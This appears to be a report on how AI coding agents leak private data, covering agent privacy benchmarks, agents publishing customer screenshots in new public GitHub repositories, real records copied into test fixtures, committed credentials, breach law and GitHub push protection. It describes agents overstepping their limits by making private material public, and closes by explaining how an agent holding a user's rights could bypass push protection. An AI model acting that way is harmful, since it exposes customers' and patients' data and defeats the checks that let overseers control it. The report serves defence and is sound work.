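The models in AgentDAM are now obsolete, but later tests show that newer ones have the same problem. In June 2026, Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests in a workspace with a messenger, a calendar and other personal apps. On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of the tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8%, but it refused 41.9% of the requests and leaked in about a third of those it attempted.

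In October, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) published results for current models in *AgentCIScope*, using 936 tasks across 11 applications. Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code had the lowest leak rate, at 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 94.4%. When each agent repeated every task five times, Opus 5 leaked at least once on 46.0% of tasks. The software around the model also affected the leak rate. In OpenClaw, Opus 5 leaked on 43.6% of tasks in a single run.

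None of these numbers is an estimate of how often agents leak in ordinary work, because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that would tempt an agent to overshare, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. For the same reason, the higher rates don't show that agents have become more careless since AgentDAM. Neither test covers a coding agent posting to GitHub. The nearest equivalent is the Atlassian tools in Guo and colleagues' test, since Atlassian makes the issue tracker Jira. Most models leaked into those tools particularly often, but Opus 5 and GPT-6 did not.

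In AgentCIScope, agents disclosed credit card details in 17.1% of cases and US social security numbers in 29.4%, but personal preferences in 84.7%. An agent may therefore recognise Moen's account number as private and still include the story about the hospital. Guo and colleagues also found that requests for a self-contained text encourage agents to include sensitive details from nearby material. This is worrying for bug reports, because maintainers often ask for self-contained ones. They should ask for a self-contained example of the fault, without the history of how a customer discovered it.

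### Instructions and limits on context

Instructions can help newer agents considerably. Goel and Gurevych tried three sets of instructions on three agents, and each set reduced leaks on attempted tasks from 51.7% to between 16% and 19%. The agents also included the required information more often. One set made the agent name the recipient and what was appropriate for that recipient before writing. For a public issue, the recipient is anyone on the internet, which an agent thinking about one maintainer might otherwise overlook.

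A separate model that edited the finished text did worse. It also reduced leaks, but it didn't know the task and deleted so much that the share of usable results fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. A reviewer, human or automatic, needs to know what the issue is for.

Telling an agent not to share private material still leaves that material in its context. In Roh and colleagues' shopping tests, agents still overshared when told not to, and sometimes overshared more. Removing the irrelevant details by hand first improved task success by up to 17.9%. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had tried to automate this step with GPT-4o and were not satisfied with the results, though a current model might do better.

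For Moen's ticket, Keller could split the work between two sessions. The first reads the ticket and reduces the fault to a line of code, an error message and a version number. The second receives only these and drafts the public issue, so it cannot mention the hospital. The first session could still pass on too much, but Keller can quickly check the three items before the second session starts, and review the draft before approving it for posting.

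## Customer screens and client notes in new public repositories

Codex posted its bug report to an existing bug tracker. Agents have also created new public repositories and put private material in them. Most of the known cases involve screenshots that show a customer's name.

### What Glow found

*PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026 by the research team of the security company Glow, describes more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published on GitHub, mostly through their agents. The images were in more than 900 repositories. In 93% of cases, the repository was under an employee's own username rather than in the employer's GitHub organisation. The unnamed employers included healthcare, finance and government bodies and a leading AI lab. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) and *13000 скриншотов из 343 компаний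 оказались в открытом GitHub из-за ИИ-агентов* (Antipov, 2026) give the exact number of organisations as 343.

A developer at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent checked it, then created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots there for the reviewers. The screenshots showed billing records for a customer, a utility company. The manufacturer's security team didn't know about the repository, and the images were still online when Glow reported them.

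Glow investigated cases that began when a developer asked an agent to show that a visual change had worked, but in its account of them it doesn't explain how it searched GitHub. Some of the images would have been easy to find, because one upload tool gives every image the same tag. Antipov points out that Glow didn't release a full list of organisations or a dataset, so nobody else can repeat the count.

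The totals also don't show how many images contained personal data. Glow mentions customer records, but many of the screenshots may show only menus, buttons and unreleased features. One software vendor accounts for over a thousand of the files. It's unclear how many agents received the same kind of request and handled it safely, so the numbers don't give a leak rate.

### Why agents made public repositories

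People reviewing a change to a screen usually want to see the screen before and after. A developer can drag two screenshots into the pull request in a browser, and GitHub stores the files and adds the links. According to GitHub's *More secure private attachments* (2023), viewers must log in to see new images attached to a private repository this way. Before May 2023, anyone with the link could open such images.

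Agents usually work at a command line, where this upload wasn't available. *The Day My Custom CLI Tool Retired*, by a developer who had built a workaround, explains that GitHub's interface for issue comments accepted only text and that its upload server rejected the tokens that programs use to log in. An agent could commit the screenshots to the private repository and link to them, but GitHub fetches images for display without logging in, so an ordinary link would show a broken image.

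A public repository solves the display problem. If Keller's agent had changed the invoice screen, it might have run these commands:

```
gh repo create pr-assets --public --clone
cp invoice-after.png pr-assets/
cd pr-assets
git add invoice-after.png
git commit -m "Add screenshot for review"
git push origin HEAD
```

The agent would then link to the image from the private pull request. A reviewer would see a normal screenshot in a private discussion and have little reason to suspect that anyone could download it. If Okafor's overdue invoices were on the screen, they would be public too. By default, the first command creates the repository under the account gh is logged in to, which probably explains why so many of the images were under employees' own usernames.

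Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. The agent had to change the colour of a header in a Minesweeper game and show the result. It created a public repository with two screenshots, explaining that "GitHub cannot render images from a private repo in a PR description". It called the public repository the only way to show reviewers the images without adding anything besides the game's one file to the private repository.

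The agent had noticed that the repository was private, but it treated this as a technical obstacle to displaying the images, and its explanation doesn't address whether they should be public. Glow considers the reasoning representative of many of the real cases, and Antipov notes that the behaviour wasn't limited to one company's models. Still, Glow describes only one laboratory run, and because a picture of Minesweeper is harmless, the test can't show whether the agent would have hesitated to publish a billing screen.

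Glow presents the explanation as the agent's internal thought process, but the explanation is in the past tense, so the agent may have written it after creating the repository, perhaps as a report to the developer. If so, some developers may have had a chance to learn that the repository was public but missed the sentence about it.

The agent was also wrong that it had no other way. *Images in Issues and Comments* (2026), a guide for agents, recommends putting the images on a branch of the same repository and using a link that works for logged-in viewers. This would have kept the images off the game's main branch, but not out of the repository. *gh-image* (2026), a command-line tool released in March, copied the browser's upload process and kept images from private repositories private. But it needed the user's browser session, which is a lot of access to give an agent for a screenshot. The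 agent could also have left the files on the developer's computer and asked the developer to drag them into the page.

### gitshot and the shared skill

About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small open-source program. In *gitshot*, vipulgupta2048 describes the program as built for agents and offers a skill for more than 40 agents. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The command `gitshot after.png --pr 42` uploads an image and posts it on a pull request. If gh is logged in and the user hasn't set up another image host, gitshot creates a public repository called gitshot-images and attaches the file to a release there. If gh isn't logged in, gitshot sends the image to Catbox, an outside file host.

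vipulgupta2048 warns users not to upload internal dashboards or private data this way. The warning is clear, but it is in the project's documentation, and an agent that has learned the command from a skill or a colleague's notes may never read it. gitshot could instead check whether the pull request belongs to a private repository, and refuse to use a public one for its images.

Glow found more than 100 public accounts that had leaked internal work through gitshot. At one financial firm, the leaked files included a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client and two recordings of someone going through the system for moving money. At a payments company, four employees each had a gitshot repository.

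At the software vendor with over a thousand files, agents began posting screenshots publicly in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen of them had saved the method as a skill to use on every development ticket. They uploaded screenshots and recordings with summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. The agent in Glow's laboratory had at least considered where to put the images, but an agent following a skill has little reason to reconsider, so one bad decision can become routine for a whole team.

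Skills can also spread a safer method. In the skill *github image upload*, jssblck (2026) tells the agent to use GitHub's own command-line upload and to publish only what the task authorises. If the installed version of gh is too old, the agent should finish preparing the screenshots and report which version it needs, without upgrading gh.

### The command-line upload

The official upload arrived four weeks before Glow's report. On 1 September 2026 GitHub (2026) added an `--attach` option to version 2.99.0 of gh and mentioned coding agents among its users. Keller's agent could now replace the six commands with one:

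```
gh pr comment 214 --attach './invoice-after.png#Invoice list after the fix'
```

The text after the `#` describes the image for people who can't see it. A less official route existed before September. On 3 August, Sheldon (2026) showed in *How to programmatically upload attachments to GitHub Issues, Pull Requests, and Comments* that GitHub's upload server accepted an ordinary login token. GitHub hadn't documented this, and Sheldon wondered whether it was a mistake.

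Glow began contacting the affected organisations on 9 September, after `--attach` came out, so the new option was probably not a response to its findings. Glow's report still describes the upload as limited to browsers. Antipov corrected this the next day in an article that contains no reply from GitHub, Anthropic or gitshot's author.

The new option doesn't remove the old public repositories or change skills that already contain the workaround. It requires write access to the repository, and at launch it didn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. A model trained before September may have no information about the option unless it checks the program's help text.

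Credentials were another difficulty. At launch, `--attach` worked with the token from an ordinary gh login or a classic personal access token, either of which can usually also create public repositories. A company that had given its agents a token valid for only one repository may therefore have blocked the safe upload along with the dangerous workaround. Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* lists a 23 October fix that has GitHub's server determine which GitHub App tokens can attach files, which should help agents that have their own identity.

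Agents can now attach more than pictures to an issue. GitHub's *Issue artifacts are now in public preview* (2026) announced support for plans, research, root-cause analyses and HTML pages. This gives agents a proper place for their working documents, but an analysis of why Moen's export failed could easily include his details. Using this feature protects him only if the issue is private.

### A consultant's notes on GitHub

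Six months before Glow's report, text was exposed in a similar way. CybelAngel's *How an AI Tool Pushed Client Strategy Notes to GitHub* describes a public repository of 880 notes belonging to a senior consultant at a French technology consultancy. CybelAngel, which looks for its clients' data online, detected the repository on 28 March 2026. The consultant kept the notes in Obsidian, a program that stores notes as text files.

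The notes named contacts at client companies and covered candidates, partnerships and meetings with executives. One recorded a January meeting with a client's chief data and analytics officer about the client's investment priorities and plans for 2027. CybelAngel found references to dozens of its own clients and sent formal reports to six. The repository was public for about 48 hours, and CybelAngel doesn't know who read or copied it.

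CybelAngel suspects Claude Code was involved because the repository contained a CLAUDE.md file, which Claude Code can write itself. According to that file, the folder was not a Git repository and its notes were synchronised through Apple's iCloud. The repository also had no `.gitignore`, the file that lists what Git should leave out, and its introductory page contained only the name of the note collection. CybelAngel thinks either Claude Code created and pushed the repository while following an instruction, or the consultant did so by hand after using Claude Code, but says it cannot confirm which.

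This evidence is weaker than the report's title suggests. The CLAUDE.md file is a good sign that someone had used Claude Code in the folder, but it doesn't show who pushed the notes. A person in a hurry could also have skipped the `.gitignore` and left the old description in place. A Claude Code trailer in the commit message would have been better evidence, but CybelAngel doesn't mention the commit message. The consultant may have asked for a backup on GitHub, in which case the only mistake was making the repository public.

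Neither the people named in the notes nor the utility company in the billing screenshots had any control over the consultant's computer or accounts, regardless of who pushed the files.

### Where the usual checks fail

Companies commonly scan the repositories in their own GitHub organisation. Such a scan would miss nearly all of Glow's cases, and a client's scan would miss the consultant's notes. The problem is older than coding agents. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl on GitHub* (2021) warned companies with no public code that their developers probably had their own public repositories and could leak company data there.

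| Check | Billing screenshots | gitshot images | Consultant's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of the affected company's own repositories | Misses them | Misses most of them | Misses them |
| Text scan of the public repository | Reads only file names and captions | The same, and the file list may look empty | Can read them, but few contain a fixed pattern |
| Text recognition in images | Can read the names on the screen | The same, if it opens files attached to releases | Unnecessary |
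| Limit on creating public repositories | Works if it covers personal accounts | Works if it also covers programs the agent runs | Works only on the consultant's side |
| Audit of employees' accounts | Finds them after publication | The same, if it includes releases | Only the consultancy could do this |

A client could have searched the notes in public repositories for its own name, but a text search would miss a name in a screenshot because it is stored as pixels.

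### Reading the text in images

Optical character recognition (OCR) extracts the text in an image and records where each word is. A detector can then look for personal data in the text, and another program can cover any it finds before an agent uploads the image. hunted.space's *Privshot* lists a product that does this for names, addresses, card numbers and other details, then asks the user to review the result. Vatz, in *Keep Sensitive Info Out of Your Screenshots*, describes similar software that blurs them. Neither page gives accuracy figures. Privshot's solid box is safer than a blur, because people can sometimes reconstruct blurred text.

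A name stays visible if either step misses it. Suppose OCR reads 95% of the names on a screen correctly and the detector recognises 90% of those. Together they catch 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the names. On a screen with 20 customers, about three names would remain visible on average. If the errors are independent, the software would hide all 20 names in only about 4% of such screenshots (0.855²⁰). Recordings are harder to redact, because a name that the software misses in one frame is public even if the software hides it in every other frame.

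OCR also cannot distinguish real customers from invented ones, and it does not detect faces in profile pictures. It is more useful for blocking an upload than for redacting the image automatically, because blocking requires finding only one of the 20 names. Filling the screen with invented customers before taking the screenshot protects real customers better.

### Limits on new public repositories

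GitHub lets an organisation stop its members from creating public repositories inside it, but they can still create them under their personal accounts. GitHub's managed accounts, which a company controls, are stricter because they cannot create public repositories anywhere. Even then, an agent could create one through the developer's personal account if gh is also logged in to it.

Software around the agent could instead block `gh repo create` with the `--public` option. This would have stopped the commands in Keller's example, but it wouldn't stop `gitshot after.png --pr 42`, which creates the repository although nothing in the command refers to one. An agent can also send the request directly to GitHub's web API, where a new personal repository is public unless the request specifies otherwise. A token that cannot create repositories would block all of these routes on GitHub. To block uploads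 to Catbox and similar hosts, the company would also have to limit which sites the agent can reach.

Glow, quoted in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026), recommends configuring agents not to work unattended and making the security team responsible for that setting. Requiring developers to approve an agent's actions would help if they saw the word "public" in the request. It would help much less with the gitshot command, which looks like a harmless way to post a picture.

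A complete ban on agents creating new public repositories would get in the way of developers who publish open-source projects and give them a reason to turn it off. Having the agent ask for confirmation each time seems a better compromise. New public repositories are rare enough that people might read the question.

### Audits of personal accounts

Glow advises companies to start by listing everyone who has committed to their private repositories, including people who have left, and to check those people's public accounts. The check should include gists and releases, because images attached to a release don't appear in the repository's file list. If the company finds something, it should remove every copy it can and replace any readable passwords.

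In such an audit, an employer looks through its employees' personal accounts. Even if it reads only public pages, it can learn about their hobbies, political projects or search for another job. The employer should tell staff about the audit and limit it to work material. The audit will miss any accounts the employer doesn't know about.

The audit would miss images hosted on other sites. ClawKit's *github-image-hosting* offers a skill that uploads screenshots to an outside host, which needs no login and keeps them for seven days. Antipov also mentions 53 cases at OpenAI in which agents sent users' images to outside hosts during tasks. Companies that want a separate image host can choose one with access controls. Argos' *Media Sharing*, for example, offers links that only the customer's team can open, but these require its paid plan.

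A company could find many of these images by searching its own pull requests rather than its employees' accounts. The agents published the images for reviewers to see, so the pull requests should contain the links. A text search for images hosted outside the private repository would find links to personal accounts and other hosts, including those used by former employees. The links would remain even after the outside host deleted the images, so the company could work out whose data had been public and tell them.

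## Customer and patient records copied into test data

A test fixture can contain a customer's record as text, which is easier for anyone to search and copy than a screenshot of the same record. Developers exposed patients' records through public repositories long before coding agents existed, usually by publishing a password rather than the records themselves.

### Patient records exposed through GitHub in 2020

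In 2020 the Dutch security researcher Jelle Ursem checked whether public code on GitHub gave access to medical data. He found some in ten minutes, according to TechTarget's *9 GitHub Repositories Found Leaking Health Data from Over 150K Patients*. He searched for phrases such as "medicaid password FTP", found logins that developers had written into their code, and used them. He and DataBreaches.net, a news site about data leaks, then published a report on nine US organisations that had exposed the records of 150,000 to 200,000 patients. There were probably more, because Ursem stopped searching to warn the organisations, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Data Leaks on GitHub*.

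At MaineCare, a public health programme in Maine, a login in the code gave access to the records of 75,000 people. At the software company Xybion, another gave access to a billing system with nearly 7,000 patients and more than 11,000 insurance claims. In both cases the repository contained the login but not the records, which were on the organisation's own systems.

The case of VirMedica, which makes software for obtaining medicines, comes closest to direct copying of patient records. TechTarget mentions large spreadsheet files alongside a file-server login, and details of about 40,000 patients, including diagnoses. But VirMedica's lawyers established that only Ursem's IP address had accessed the files. This suggests the files were on a server with an access log, not on GitHub, which doesn't tell owners who has read a public file.

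Warning the organisations took months. Duo's *Medical Data Leaks Linked to Hardcoded Credentials in Code* reports that Ursem either found no way to contact them or got no answer. At least three of the nine deliberately ignored early warnings because, they later said, they suspected a trick. The report left one organisation unnamed because its data were still accessible. One contractor had published the logins of five employers, and at least one outsider cloned the data while the repositories were still public.

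Suppliers still leak healthcare logins. Flare, which sells leak monitoring, describes one case in *15,000+ Leaked Healthcare Secrets Found*. A supplier building an AI scheduling tool had left a packaged program in a public registry, and the package contained an administrator's login to a medical application.

### Why an agent might copy a real record

Many bugs depend on one unusual record, such as an invoice with an odd date. An agent has to reproduce the bug before fixing it, so it reads the live system's log or queries its database. The quickest way to test the fix is to save the failing record as a fixture and run the code on it. Developers keep this regression test so that the bug can't return unnoticed, and committing the test also commits the record.

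Some testing tools save much more than the failing record. vcrpy, a Python library, records a program's exchange with a web service in a file called a cassette, so later tests can run without the service. If the program needs one invoice but the service returns a page of 50, the cassette stores all 50, including the customers' details. Snapshot files can also save more data than a test needs. An agent can create either kind of file with one command, without anyone looking at the contents.

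Human developers copy records for the same reasons. Agents may do it more often because they write so many tests and because copying a long record takes them no effort.

### One record from log to commit

In this invented example, a health centre in Nordvik, a town of 2,000 people, bills its patients with software from Keller's company. The software gives older patients a discount, and on 17 November it fails on one invoice. The log contains the whole record:

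```
2026-11-17 08:41:22 ERROR invoice=88213
{"clinic": "Nordvik Health Centre", "patient": "Astrid Solheim",
 "born": "1948-02-29", "treatment": "alcohol dependence, session 6",
 "total": 1240}
ValueError: day is out of range for month
```

Solheim was born on 29 February. To calculate her age, the program looks for her birthday in 2026, which has no such date, and stops. Keller's agent corrects the calculation, copies the record from the log into a file and writes a test that loads it:

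```python
def test_age_discount():
    invoice = load("fixtures/invoice_88213.json")
    assert age_on(invoice["born"], "2026-11-17") == 78
```

The agent commits the fix, the test and the fixture with the message "Fix age discount for birthdays on 29 February". Neither the message nor the code mentions Solheim, so a reviewer who skips the fixture will see nothing wrong. If the repository is public, anyone can read about her treatment as soon as the agent pushes.

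The test uses only one of the five fields in the record. The agent didn't need a fixture at all:

```python
def test_age_discount():
    assert age_on("1952-02-29", "2026-11-17") == 74
```

Like the first version, this one fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The next developer can also see what the fault was without opening a separate file, which the first version requires.

### How often agents do this

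There is little public evidence that coding agents commit real records. CybelAngel's *AI Coding Tools and Public Repository Data Leaks* lists "sensitive business data included in test fixtures" among the company's most common findings. It also reports a rise in serious leaks through public repositories from late 2025 to early 2026, and attributes the rise to code written by language models. But CybelAngel gives no counts or individual cases, doesn't explain how it identifies such code, and sells the monitoring it recommends. Its more plausible claim is that staff in sales, personnel and customer support now build small programs around client data without training in how to protect it.

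The better-documented leaks happened in other ways. The billing records that Glow found were in screenshots. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes more than 5,000 web applications, built with AI tools such as Lovable and Replit, that exposed personal and corporate data. In those cases the running application was open to the public, regardless of whether its code was.

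The shortage of cases could mean that agents rarely copy real records, or that nobody notices when they do. When a thief uses a stolen password, the owner may see the login, but reading Solheim's record leaves no such trace. Someone who found it on GitHub would also struggle to tell it from the invented patients in other projects' fixtures.

### The Together AI leak

A confirmed leak from 2026 followed the indirect route that Ursem had found. Together AI runs AI models for other companies, whose programs send it prompts. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI notified customers of a leak that affected some of the prompts they had sent in June and July.

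Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports the company's account of the leak. Together AI had collected samples of prompts to three models for testing, mostly on four days, and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A coding agent working on xorl, one of the company's public GitHub projects, committed a credential that gave access to the Hugging Face repository. An automated scan detected the credential and the company reverted the commit, but someone had already used it to download the samples. The intruder searched the samples for more credentials and tested the ones they found.

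Five of those were decoys. Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) describes how the industrial security company Dragos planted such decoys in two million prompts to AI services. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) explains that each decoy can be learned from only one prompt, so anyone who uses it must have read that prompt.

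The agent at Together AI published a key to the place where customers' data were stored, but it didn't copy any of the data into the repository, so the case differs from Solheim's in several ways.

| | Copied record | Committed credential |
|---|---|---|
| What becomes public | The record itself | A key to a store of records |
| People affected | Those in the file | Potentially everyone in the store |
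| Can a scanner for credentials find it? | Usually not | Often, if the key has a known format |
| What limits the damage | Removing every copy, if that is possible | Cancelling the key before anyone uses it |

A prompt from a coding agent can contain anything in the agent's context, including a log like the one that mentioned Solheim's treatment. When Faisal's article appeared on 22 November, Together AI was still checking whether the samples contained sensitive personal information. The company had no reason to believe that the intruder had shared the samples, and understood that the intruder's copies no longer existed.

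The samples were live data kept for testing. If Together AI had tested with invented prompts, the key would have given access to nothing of value. The company has since made "zero data retention" the default for new accounts, which means it shouldn't store their prompts. It has also moved to short-lived or narrowly limited credentials, changed its rules for coding agents and begun checking every pull request for credentials. In a public project, outsiders can read a pull request as soon as it opens, so this check can find a credential only after it has been exposed.

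Marking requests for zero retention does not always protect them from theft either. The Hacker News reports that thieves inside the providers Dragos studied had taken some requests marked this way. In the largest of those breaches, the attacker seems to have copied requests as they arrived, before any model processed them.

Claude Code can also expose database passwords through its saved settings. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) describes how the security company Apiiro traced secrets in 1,994 repositories to the "don't ask again" option for approving commands. Claude Code saves the approved command, including any password in it, to a file that can end up in a commit. A database query that names a customer could presumably become public in the same way.

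### Why replacing the name is not enough

Suppose Keller's agent had changed "Astrid Solheim" to "Jane Doe" and left the rest of the record alone. People up to the age of 80 have about 29,000 possible dates of birth. In a town of 2,000, the expected number of other residents who share Solheim's date of birth is about 2,000 ÷ 29,000, or 0.07. She is almost certainly the only one, so a neighbour who knows her date of birth could learn about her treatment. Clinic staff could also identify her by looking up the invoice number in the file name.

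Even in larger places, many people could be identified from a few details. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that 87% of people in the United States had a unique combination of sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code. Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%.

Replacing a value with its hash doesn't solve the problem either. Norwegian phone numbers usually have eight digits, so there are at most 100 million. An ordinary laptop can hash them all in minutes and find the one that matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, provided the key isn't in the repository too.

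### Masking that keeps the fault

Masking means replacing real values with invented ones. It is useful when a fault depends on several fields at once. The agent can replace one field at a time and rerun the test on the unfixed code. If the same error appears, the real value was unnecessary and the invented one can stay. If the error disappears, the agent has to work out which property of the real value caused it and invent another value with that property.

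| Field | Real value | Masked value | Property to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 88213 | 1 | None |
| Clinic | Nordvik Health Centre | Clinic A | None |
| Patient | Astrid Solheim | Test Patient | None |
| Date of birth | 1948-02-29 | 1952-02-29 | Falls on 29 February |
| Treatment | Alcohol dependence, session 6 | Consultation | None |
| Total | 1240 | 1000 | None |

Another fault might depend on the length of a surname or a total that rounds badly. Faults can also depend on links between records. If the program fails only when two invoices belong to one patient, the agent has to give both invoices the same invented patient. To keep replacements consistent, masking software often stores a list of real values and their replacements. Anyone with that list can reverse the masking, so it has to stay out of the repository.

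The agent also has to finish masking before its first commit, or the real record will stay in the history.

### Synthetic records and reserved values

A team can avoid most masking by preparing synthetic records, which describe people who don't exist. But randomly generated records seldom contain the unusual values that break programs. For example, only one day in 1,461 is 29 February, so a set of 1,000 patients with random birth dates has only about a 50% chance of including anyone born on that day. Developers therefore need to add such cases deliberately, and add another whenever a new fault appears in production.

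Some software generates synthetic records by learning from real ones. It can produce more realistic data, but it may also reproduce an unusual person's record almost unchanged, so the team should compare the output with the originals.

An invented email address or phone number may belong to a real person. If a test sends messages, that person could receive them. Standards bodies and telephone regulators have reserved some values that are safe to use:

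| Kind of value | Reserved for examples or fiction |
|---|---|
| Email and web addresses | `example.com`, `example.org`, `example.net`, and names ending in `.example` |
| Names that should never work online | Names ending in `.test` or `.invalid` |
| IP addresses | `192.0.2.x`, `198.51.100.x` and `203.0.113.x` |
| North American phone numbers | 555-0100 to 555-0199, after an area code |
| UK mobile numbers | 07700 900000 to 07700 900999 |

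A project can require these values in its instructions for agents. If everyone follows the rule, any other address in a fixture is worth checking. Names have no reserved range, so an obviously artificial one such as "Test Patient" is better than a realistic one that a reviewer would have to check.

### Keeping production data away from the agent

The simplest change for Keller's company would be to stop writing whole records to the log, because an agent can't copy a record it has never read. The invoice number, the error message and the line of code where the program stopped would probably have been enough to find this fault.

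For harder faults, the company could give the agent a masked copy of the database, or the agent could write a diagnostic script for an authorised engineer to run on the real one. The script might report that the failing date is the last day of February in a leap year, without returning the date itself. These limits work only if the agent can't find a production password in a configuration file or in the code, where Ursem found logins.

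Restricting access slows down repairs. A masked copy may lack the property that causes the fault, and a clinic that can't bill anyone won't want to wait for a better copy. In an emergency, Keller could split the work between two sessions, as with Moen's ticket, and give live data only to the session that can't access GitHub. This would take more work than using one agent, but the company would need to do it only occasionally.

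### The law on live data in tests

CNIL, the French data protection authority, advises developers to test with invented data. It warns in its developer guide that testing with production data means using the data for a purpose other than the one the company collected it for.

In 2018 the Hungarian telecoms company Digi copied customers' data into a test database after a server fault. It forgot to delete the copy, and an ethical hacker accessed it the next year. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a company may use customer data in a database for testing and correcting errors if this is compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, but may not keep the copy longer than the tests and corrections require.

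Keller's company might be able to justify a temporary copy of Solheim's record under this ruling, if its contract with the clinic also allowed it. Committing the record as a regression test is much harder to justify, even in a private repository, because developers keep such tests indefinitely and every clone contains them. The test would work equally well with an invented date, so keeping the real record serves no purpose.

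In 2021, the Norwegian data protection authority fined the country's sports confederation 1.25 million kroner after a test of a cloud service left data on 3.2 million people online for 87 days. The authority thought the confederation could have used synthetic data, or far fewer real records.

### Notifying a breach

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure, so nobody has to break in for the duty to notify to apply. Under Article 33, a controller must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The duty depends on the risk to the people concerned:

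| Risk to people | What the controller must do |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | Keep an internal record of the breach |
| Likely | Also notify the regulator |
| Likely to be high | Also tell the people affected, without undue delay |

A strongly encrypted file will often fall in the first row if the key is safe. Solheim's record probably belongs in the last row, even though it concerns only one person, because it links an identifiable patient to treatment for alcohol dependence. A short exposure lowers the risk, but it is difficult to prove that nobody saw the record. GitHub shows a repository's owner how many times people have cloned or visited it in the past 14 days but doesn't identify them, so Keller could not point to one IP address as VirMedica's lawyers could.

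In the example, the clinic is the controller because it decides why to process its patients' data. Keller's company is a processor, which must tell the clinic about a breach without undue delay. Suppose Keller finds the fixture at 10:00 on Thursday 19 November and calls the clinic at 11:00. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, treats the clinic as aware from the time of the call. The clinic has until late Sunday morning to notify the regulator, since weekends count. If it doesn't have all the facts by then, it can send a first notification on time and add the rest later.

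The European Commission's 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the deadline for notifying the regulator to 96 hours and require notification only when the risk is likely to be high. Solheim's case would probably still have to be reported, but many leaks of ordinary contact details would not.

Under the board's guidance, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and it should investigate a possible breach promptly. A warning may come from a stranger, as it did in 2020. An organisation that leaves such a message unread may struggle to persuade a regulator that it acted without delay. Duo recommends publishing an address for these reports and having someone monitor it.

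## Push protection on GitHub and its extension to personal data

Nordvik Health Centre would have had no breach to report if GitHub had refused the push that contained Solheim's record. GitHub already checks pushes for many kinds of password and key, and refuses a push that contains one. An organisation can add its own patterns to this check, including patterns for data other than credentials.

### What push protection checks

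Secret scanning searches repositories for known credential formats and raises an alert when it finds one. Push protection runs this search during a push and blocks the push if it finds a match. GitHub's *What is push protection?* lists what the feature covers: command-line pushes, commits and file uploads on the website, requests to the web API, and calls to GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents tools for working with the site. The web API coverage seems to be limited to requests that write files, since GitHub scans ordinary comments only after someone has posted them.

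There are two versions of push protection, and an agent may encounter either.

| | For repositories | For users |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Off until an administrator enables it | On |
| Where it applies | Every push to the protected repository | The user's pushes to any public repository |
| Organisation's own patterns | Yes | No |
| Reason for a bypass | Required | Not required |
| Alert after a bypass | Yes | No |

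GitHub doesn't say that push protection checks commit messages, author fields, trailers or branch names. The error message gives a file and line number for each match, which suggests that push protection reads only file contents. It would therefore probably miss the private addresses in the July Claude Code report and a customer's name in a commit message. GitHub's separate email block covers only some of the author fields.

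GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope* lists further gaps. GitHub doesn't check pushes over 50 MB to a public repository, and it may let a push through if the check takes too long. Database exports and recorded web responses can be very large, which makes both gaps more likely. Administrators can also exclude folders from secret scanning, and push protection then ignores those folders too. They often exclude test fixtures because these are full of dummy keys, but an agent is especially likely to put a copied customer record there.

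### What happens when GitHub refuses a push

Suppose Keller's company has added a pattern for its customers' account numbers. Her agent copies Moen's log into a fixture, commits it, makes another commit and pushes both. The refusal would contain something like this:

```
remote:   —— Customer account number ————————————————
remote:    locations:
remote:      - commit: 4d1f0a8
remote:        path: fixtures/export.log:2
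remote:      - commit: 91c7be3
remote:        path: fixtures/export.log:2
```

The message doesn't repeat the number, but the agent can use the message to find it. The agent then has to remove the number from every commit that contains it, whereas correcting only the latest commit can be enough to get past the email block. GitHub's *Working with push protection from the command line* explains how to amend the latest commit or rewrite earlier ones.

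The full message also includes a web address where the person who pushed can allow the secret. Anyone else who opens it gets a "not found" error. By default, anyone with write access can bypass the block by choosing one of three reasons, and then has three hours to push again. GitHub designed these reasons for credentials, and they don't suit personal data well.

| Reason | Alert | Problem if the match is a customer's record |
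|---|---|---|
| "It's used in tests" | Closed | The customer may still be real |
| "It's a false positive" | Closed | Someone has to know that the record is invented |
| "I'll fix it later" | Open | In a public repository, the record is already exposed |

GitHub also records the bypass in the audit log. It emails the owners, security managers and administrators who are watching the repository. The email links to the secret and includes the reason chosen for the bypass.

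An agent that has just written a fixture could truthfully choose "It's used in tests". That is a good reason to allow a dummy key, but it would also be true of Solheim's record. GitHub would then close the alert automatically, and the emails might be the only prompt for anyone to look at the file.

### An agent with a user's rights

An agent that pushes with Keller's login has Keller's right to bypass the block. If it can also control her browser, it can open the address and choose a reason. GitHub's web API can record a bypass too, so an agent with a suitable token may not need the browser. Keller's name would appear in the audit log in either case, because the agent used her account.

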